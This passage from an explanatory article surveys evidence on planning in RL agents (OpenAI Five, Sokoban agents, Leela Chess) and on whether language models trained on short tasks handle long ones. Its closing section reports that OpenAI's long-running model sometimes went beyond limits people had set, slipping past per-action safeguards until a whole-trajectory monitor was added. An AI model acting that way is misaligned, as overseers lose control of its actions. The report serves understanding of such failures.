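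They also tracked the predictions during the two games against OG. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map. The team was about to take those towers 55 seconds later, and by then the predictions also included towers inside the enemy base. The team attacked these after another 29 seconds. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. The team reached it 27 seconds later, when the predictions also included a tower on the left side of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero arrived to defend that second tower, and the decoders stopped predicting an attack on it.

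The dropped attack looks like a revised plan, but an agent that only reacts would also turn away from a defended tower. Berner and colleagues describe an equally ambiguous case from the first game. All five heroes attacked a tower, but just before it fell, a few defenders appeared, and most of the heroes chased them a fair distance away. Leaving the tower looks like a reaction to the best immediate opportunity, but it could also be good planning, because OpenAI rewarded the whole team for a tower, including heroes who had left.

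### What the 30 to 90 seconds can show

Ninety seconds is about a tenth of the final agent's 14-minute reward horizon and about 4% of the 38-minute first game against OG. A reward 90 seconds away kept about 90% of its weight in training. Training rewarded plans of this length, and such plans are not evidence that the agent planned beyond its horizon.

The agent may have had longer plans that the decoders could not find, so the upper limit of 90 seconds may come partly from the method. The correct decoder output is only 0.08 for an event five minutes away and below 0.01 for one ten minutes away, almost the same as for an event that never happens. The outputs also mix likelihood with time, so a tower that will certainly fall in 90 seconds gets the same number as one with a 47% chance of falling immediately.

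It is also unclear whether the decoders found plans. They predicted enemy attacks and the hero's own death, which the agent was presumably not planning. In one sequence the death prediction rose sharply, and the hero then narrowly escaped. The memory state evidently contains forecasts, but a forecast that the team will soon attack a tower need not be an intention to attack it. Raiman and colleagues report no comparison with decoders that received only the current observation. A spectator who saw five heroes walking towards a tower behind their own troops could make the same prediction from the map.

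### The win predictor

OpenAI Five's win predictor covered a much longer period because it estimated the result of the match without a discount. In the first game against OG, the estimate dropped after about five minutes, when the humans killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in close succession. At about 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three human heroes in a row and gathered in the middle lane, and the predictor put its chance of winning at 95%. The game continued for another 20 minutes, longer than the reward horizon.

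Berner and colleagues also ran this game through successive versions of Rerun, the agent they had retrained from scratch. Early versions could already roughly predict which situations lead to a win. Later versions' estimates came close to the original agent's, although the two agents had learned from separate games, so the predictor had probably learned something real about Dota rather than just a quirk of one training run.

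Knowing who is ahead is different from having a plan to win. An estimated 95% chance of winning, for example, doesn't specify which tower to attack next. Berner and colleagues point out that even spectators with little experience of the game can estimate who is ahead.

The predictor is also imperfect evidence of what the discounted reward taught the agent, because its errors also adjusted the main network, though with a very small weight. Berner and colleagues say this was for historical reasons. The memory state was therefore trained slightly, but directly, to carry information about the final result, with no discount. OpenAI did not let errors in the other predictions, including those about buildings, adjust the main network, so the information those predictions drew on must have developed for other reasons.

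### Information that is present but unused

A decoder can succeed even if the agent doesn't use the information the decoder reads. Suppose OpenAI Five's memory state records that two enemy heroes have been out of sight for a while, and it usually attacks towers at such times. A decoder could predict an attack from this record, although nothing in the memory represents the attack.

To find out whether an agent uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. For OpenAI Five, they could alter the memory state until the decoders predicted an attack on a different tower, then check whether the heroes went there. Raiman and colleagues did not try this. Later researchers have done similar experiments on smaller agents, mostly ones that play Sokoban.

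In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agents in these experiments are model-free, which means nobody gave them a model of the rules or a search program. Their memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and the network updates it three times before each action.

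Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured the gap between the information that can be read from an agent's memory and the information the agent uses. They trained probes, very simple decoders, to predict several things about the agent's future. Then they altered the memory so that a probe's prediction changed, and counted how often the agent acted in line with the new prediction. The table gives prediction scores as F1, which is 100% if a probe misses nothing and raises no false alarms. The best case counts a change as successful if any of several alternatives works.

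| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Agent acts on the change, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86% | 49% | 83% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Next box | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| Next target | 54% | 5% | 13% |

The second and third probes predicted well, but changing what they read hardly affected the agent. Only changes to the box directions had a strong effect. If Taufeeque and colleagues had tested only prediction, as Raiman and colleagues did, everything the probes read might have looked like part of a plan.

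Researchers have applied the same standard to language models. In one experiment, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used probes to look for the animal that a model would name in its next sentence. Any information they found would count as planning only if it affected whether the animal appeared and the model also prepared a context in which the animal fit. The paper concludes that planning is unlikely in this case.

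### Changing the plans of Sokoban agents

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. For each square, their probes predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next enter it, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Probes given the agent's memory did far better than probes given only the board. The work on OpenAI Five lacked this comparison.

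Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the agent's memory would change its route. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added numbers to its memory that stood for "never" on the squares of the short route, and numbers for the right direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

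Altering the last of the network's three layers successfully changed the agent's own route 98.8% of the time and a box's route 80.6% of the time. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively. The researchers used 200 levels for each kind of route, but made them by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The levels were also simple, which may partly explain why the agent's own route was so much easier to change here than in the table.

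Taufeeque and colleagues, who used standard hard levels, give the clearest figure for how far ahead the plan extends. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Both groups trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.97, which gives a half-life of 23 steps and a reward horizon of 33, and both used an update window of 20 steps. The represented plan was therefore longer than the reward horizon and more than twice as long as the update window.

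This is stronger evidence for long plans than anything from OpenAI Five, but it is consistent with discounting. The agent received 10 points for completing a level and 1 for placing a box. After discounting, completing the level in 50 steps was still worth about 2.2 points, more than placing a box immediately, so training favored avoiding an early push that would prevent the agent from completing the level.

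The agent also benefited from extra computation. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait for six steps at the start, it solved 4.7% more levels. In the levels it solved only with this delay, it had otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The agent had also learned to gain time on its own by walking in circles before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. The forced wait removed about 75% of these circles. An agent that only reacted to the board would gain little from circling, because the board stays the same while it circles.

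### How a plan is stored and chosen

Some of the same researchers found a way to read the plan without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the agent's memory, each of which holds one number for every square, and found parts of planned paths in 59 of them. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. Some channels held moves more than ten steps ahead. If two boxes were to cross the same square at different times, these channels could store the later move until the first box had passed.

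When the researchers erased what these 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Directly changing the channels for the agent's own movement redirected the agent in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the earlier probe. The researchers think the probes had also picked up information that merely accompanied the plan.

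The network builds a path from both ends, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and weaken it. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The 2024 paper had found, with low confidence, no sign that the agent compares alternative plans, but suppressing the weaker path is at least a simple form of comparison.

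The numbers along a path don't fall as the path gets longer, even though training penalised every step. The agent usually prefers a short route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The agent's learned preference is therefore not a direct copy of its discounted reward. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this agent a proven example of a mesa-optimizer, an AI system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. If so, the goal they found is to get the boxes onto the targets in the current level. They didn't test whether the agent has any goal beyond the end of the level.

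These results also don't show that OpenAI Five planned in the same way. The Sokoban agent has about 1.3 million parameters, less than a hundredth of OpenAI Five's, and a memory laid out like the board. It can see the entire puzzle, and no opponent interferes with its plan. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

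### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the program Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines this network with explicit search, but they tested the network without search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't, since these were more likely to require look-ahead.

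The researchers count moves by both players, so the third move is Leela's next one after the opponent's reply. To test whether the network uses the third move to choose the first, they replaced the internal numbers for the square where the third move ends with those from a slightly different position. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares not directly involved in the first move or the change in position, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

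Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting this connection by setting a single number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random settings.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to information up to seven moves ahead. It also found that the network considers several lines of play and that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. Neither study is evidence about short reward horizons, though, because the network learned to imitate the search results of an earlier version that already looked ahead.

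An agent's plan may influence its choice without determining it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favored the winning move but its final output was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, and cutting the same connection made the correct move less likely. The late layers seemed to override it in favor of safe play. In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

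When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment fixed 519 failures but introduced 129 new ones.

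## Whether language models trained on short tasks manage long ones

OpenAI Five's reward horizon covered only part of a match, but it trained on full games. By the time it faced professionals, it had reached the fortieth minute of Dota more often than any human player. AlphaStar and the Diplomacy agents also learned from whole games. These results therefore can't show how an agent handles a task longer than any it trained on. OpenAI Five might have failed at a six-hour version of Dota, however well it played the ordinary game.

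Language models are a better test, because researchers can train them on tasks of one length and then try them on tasks several times as long. A model that manages the longer tasks may be making fewer mistakes at each step, may have learned in training how to combine steps, or may be relying on what people have written about long projects. These explanations are hard to separate, and the experiments only partly do so. The experiments all measure whether a model can complete a task, not whether it has goals beyond the task, which is the subject of Shah's argument about week-long training.

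### What limits the horizon of a language model

In reinforcement learning for language models, developers often reward a whole attempt once, at the end. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times. In its simplest form, it gives each attempt the credit

A = r − (average reward of the group)

If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing, each success gets a credit of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Usually every token in an attempt gets the attempt's credit, regardless of its position, but Ayoub and colleagues discount reasoning tokens.

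When training uses no discount, the maximum length of an attempt determines how distant a reward can be and still count. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes standard training as maximising the expected reward of attempts no longer than a fixed number of tokens. If the limit is 16,000, a correct answer at token 20,000 receives no reward. Unlike OpenAI Five's discounting, which gave distant rewards a small weight, a length limit removes them altogether. Wu and colleagues point out that the limit also teaches a model to finish early, even when it is later allowed more tokens.

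Long tasks are hard to learn when the only reward comes at the end. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) trained a small model with GRPO on simulated household tasks. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that need at most four actions and 53.5% of those that need more than seven. Between 39% and 47% of training attempts were partly successful but received the same zero reward as complete failures. Guiding the learning with milestones raised the success rate by a relative 26.2% on the short tasks and 73.6% on the long ones. OpenAI Five's tower rewards had helped with the same problem.

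Length can also mean different things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the steps a task requires from the steps an agent takes, since repeated failures can stretch a 20-step task to 80 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes task length from a model's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once. An agent can work through a long task with a short context if it keeps good summaries.

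### Fewer mistakes at each step

If any mistake ruins a task, Barak and Edelman's calculation for dead ends also applies to language models. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. A model with 99% reliability per step completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% completes them 90% of the time. A test of single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point between the two models.

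Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the task length at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p

For s = ½ and p close to 1, this is about 0.69/(1 − p). It is the formula for the reward half-life, with reliability replacing the discount factor.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
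|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

A model has to halve its error rate to double the length of task it can manage. Training on short tasks could reduce the error rate that much, so in principle a model might become good at long tasks without practising any.

The formula assumes that reliability stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, had made a mistake in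 more than half of its runs.

One problem was that the models became less reliable as they went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect at that turn when the record was correct, but errors in it still misled them. This is probably because language models first learn to continue text in its existing style, so they are more likely to make mistakes when the record is full of them.

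Qwen3 models that reason in writing before answering did not have this problem. Reinforcement learning may have shifted their behavior away from continuing the text and toward getting the answer right. Their context also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them treat each turn separately.

The researchers then asked models from 2025 to add up as many numbers as possible in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 was making about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The comparison shows that very low error rates are achievable, at least when someone else supplies the plan, but it doesn't control for the length of the models' training tasks, so it can't establish that short training was enough. Sinha and colleagues consider such reliability necessary but not sufficient for long real-world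 tasks.

When agents use tools, their error rate per step is often not constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine mostly older models. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, solved every task with two or four steps but only about one in eight with 16. If a constant error rate per step explained the 16-step result, the model would also have failed about 40% of the four-step tasks. Something about the longer tasks made each step harder, and a test that stopped at four steps would not have shown this.

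### Learning to combine steps

In *h1* (2025), Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues directly tested whether single-step skill is enough for long problems. They made the problems by chaining school mathematics questions. In one chain, the first answer is the $10 a babysitter earned, the second question is about a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and the third is about a letter with as many pages as the second answer. The model gets a reward only if the final answer is correct.

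Before this training, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 82.8% of single questions. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of chains of two. It solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues therefore give the chance of still being correct after question j as

sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

where p is the reliability on single questions and σⱼ covers everything extra that the chain demands, such as keeping track of earlier answers. For the second question, σ was about 0.51. More reinforcement learning on single questions raised it only to about 0.57. A curriculum that started with single questions and worked up to chains of five raised it to about 0.79.

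The curriculum also improved performance on chains that were longer than any in training so far:

| Chain length | Before training | After training on shorter chains | Longest chain in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 3 |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 4 |
| 6 | 0% | 3.5% | 5 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 5 |
| 8 | 0% | 2.2% | 5 |

So some of the skill transfers, but competence still falls quickly with length, and a 2.2% success rate is hardly useful in practice. The transfer is more useful in training, since a model learns from a final reward only if it sometimes earns one. On chains of five, the original model succeeded about once in 28 attempts. After training on chains of up to four, it succeeded about once in 11, which gave it more than twice as many successes to learn from in the next stage. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the data needed for a curriculum like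 this grows polynomially with task length, whereas training only on the full length needs exponentially more. Barak and Edelman's argument about distant rewards concerns the second case.

Other experiments also indicate that models need practice at combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models at lengths of 5 to 10 and tested them at up to 30. Training on single operations often made the models better at those operations but didn't reliably improve their performance on sequences, while training on sequences improved both. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models practised chains of exactly three functions and were then tested on new combinations of up to eight. Models that had only imitated worked examples got worse quickly as the chains grew, while reinforcement learning gave an average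 advantage of 40.3%.

Models need basic skills as well as practice at combining them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that small models generalised better to unfamiliar combinations of skills when they had learned the individual skills before reinforcement learning on combined tasks.

A problem's structure matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested models on a puzzle in which they combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than in training and arrange them in new ways. But they learned expressions that split into two similar halves, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones such as a − (b ÷ (c − d)), which have to be worked out in order from the innermost brackets outwards. A long project that divides into independent parts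 may therefore be easier than a shorter one in which each step depends on the one before.

The strongest evidence that skill on short tasks does not transfer easily to long ones comes from a route-finding task. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch to write the shortest path between two points on a grid. On new maps, the networks succeeded on over 90% of paths no longer than those in training. Success fell to 77% on longer paths of up to 30 steps, and to 53% on paths of 31 to 40 steps.

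The researchers then cut each long path into two halves of a familiar length. Even when a network could solve both halves separately, it solved the whole path only 81% of the time in the shorter group and 59% in the longer one, so these failures came from combining the halves. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not beat the best result from imitation. Adding slightly longer examples to the training data did help.

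This seems to conflict with the chaining experiments, where reinforcement learning helped. One difference is that Tong and colleagues required an answer with no intermediate reasoning, while Motwani's model could work through each question in writing. The route-finding result is therefore a poor guide to what a reasoning model can do, though it shows that a model can master short pieces without mastering the whole.

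### Making a long task resemble a short one

A longer task often looks different from a shorter one because results accumulate at each step. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, using tasks in which a model processes tables. At each step, the model sees all the tables made so far and chooses between two operations. After training on correct examples of four-step tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed all 20 new four-step tasks, 5 of 20 tasks with eight steps and none of 20 with 16.

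In the 16-step tasks, the model chose the right operation in 50.4% of the steps after the fourth, about as often as if it had guessed between the two options. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed next, it chose correctly 98.3% of the time and completed 18 of the 20 tasks. Four-step training had taught the model most of what it needed for the longer tasks, but it couldn't use this when the contents of the other tables were visible.

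Hiding the other tables also hints to the model which ones matter, so less clutter may not fully explain the improvement. When the researchers told the model which tables mattered but left everything visible, it improved but still did worse than when the other tables were hidden. The failure wasn't simply due to length, because models that had practised 16-step tasks with the irrelevant tables hidden completed all 50 such tasks, but none when all the tables were visible. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, completed 16 of 20 full 16-step tasks without any special training, so this weakness may shrink as models grow.

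If models struggle with long tasks because they meet situations unlike those in training, one remedy is to make each stage of the task resemble training. *Reasoning Cache* describes a method in which a model reasons for a while, summarises its progress in a paragraph or two, discards the original reasoning and continues from the summary. It can repeat this as often as necessary, and each round looks like the ones in training. Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model this way with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000, 32 times the training limit. Earlier methods had usually stopped improving at three or four times the limit.

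This is the clearest success for short training among these experiments, though the success depends on the problem. A few paragraphs can record which approaches to a competition problem have failed, but they may not be enough for a large software project, where a forgotten detail can matter days later. *QED-Nano* (2026) has since used the method to train a small model to prove theorems, with short training attempts and total reasoning equivalent to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

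Another remedy is to reduce the number of decisions. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks with the same rules that differ only in how many actions they need. Greater length alone made training unstable. Training became steadier when the model could combine several actions into one or work towards subgoals, and models trained this way also did better on longer versions of the tasks. OpenAI Five succeeded without such hierarchical methods, but it played far more practice games than most language-model agents do.

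### Knowledge from human writing

Before a language model is trained on tasks, it is trained on text that describes many long projects. It may learn from this text that a builder lays foundations first and that a programmer should keep a backup. This can make its work look farsighted even if all the tasks it was trained on were short, as may happen when general language models play Diplomacy.

This knowledge can't explain all of the results. Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan and all the facts, and performance still varied widely. Wu and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, but it also improved on a set of science problems when it had more time to reason. They take this as a sign that it learned a general procedure for making progress. Training on chains of school mathematics also raised the *h1* model's score on logic problems from 22.9% to 47.1%, although its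 geometry score fell slightly.

But nearly all these models were first trained on general human text, so the experiments can't show what training on short tasks would achieve without it. The route-finding networks had no such text, and they failed on longer paths. They were also tiny and couldn't reason before answering, so the lack of human text may explain little of their failure. A fairer test would give a capable reasoning model a long task in an invented world where human advice doesn't apply.

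### Stopping too soon and carrying on too long

On open-ended work, an agent also has to judge when it has finished. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) taught a model to do computer tasks by typing commands. They trained it to imitate examples of a stronger model's work, cutting each example off after a fixed number of tokens. They then gave each version of the model eight attempts at every task in a benchmark.

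| Tokens kept from each example | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 |

The model trained on the shortest examples tended to give up too early. Models trained on longer examples learned to recover from errors, and the number of successes that followed a mistake rose from 61 to 83 across the range of example lengths. However, the model trained on the longest examples often kept working without much benefit, and its successful attempts took more steps than with 12,000-token examples.

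Dang and colleagues got the best results by training the model first on short openings, then only on longer continuations to which it already assigned a fairly high probability. The model succeeded in 126 attempts. Even with half of the long examples, it succeeded in 122, more than when it trained on all of them from the start. The model can apparently learn most of the task from short examples, but it still needs some long ones to learn how to recover and when to stop.

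Language models also seem to need practice at trying again after a failure. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained with one, five or ten rounds of feedback. They did about equally well when they had only one try. When they had six or more, the models trained with ten rounds did best, and those trained with one had trouble using the extra tries.

### OpenAI's long-running model

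In July 2026, OpenAI described what happened when its staff began using its long-running model. The account mainly shows what short tests can miss. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but OpenAI had trained it for long tasks, so its success isn't evidence that training on short tasks transfers to long ones.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes went beyond the limits people had set. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this. Some of its safeguards judged one action at a time, but actions that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents and added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work. It then restored limited access.

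Persistence of this kind need not come from a long-range goal. OpenAI describes the unwanted actions as taken in pursuit of the user's goal, and a model can pursue that goal for days without having any goal that extends beyond the task. The model's behaviour does show that competence at long tasks can grow faster than the ability to keep to instructions during them. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, so keeping to instructions over a long task may itself require training on long tasks.
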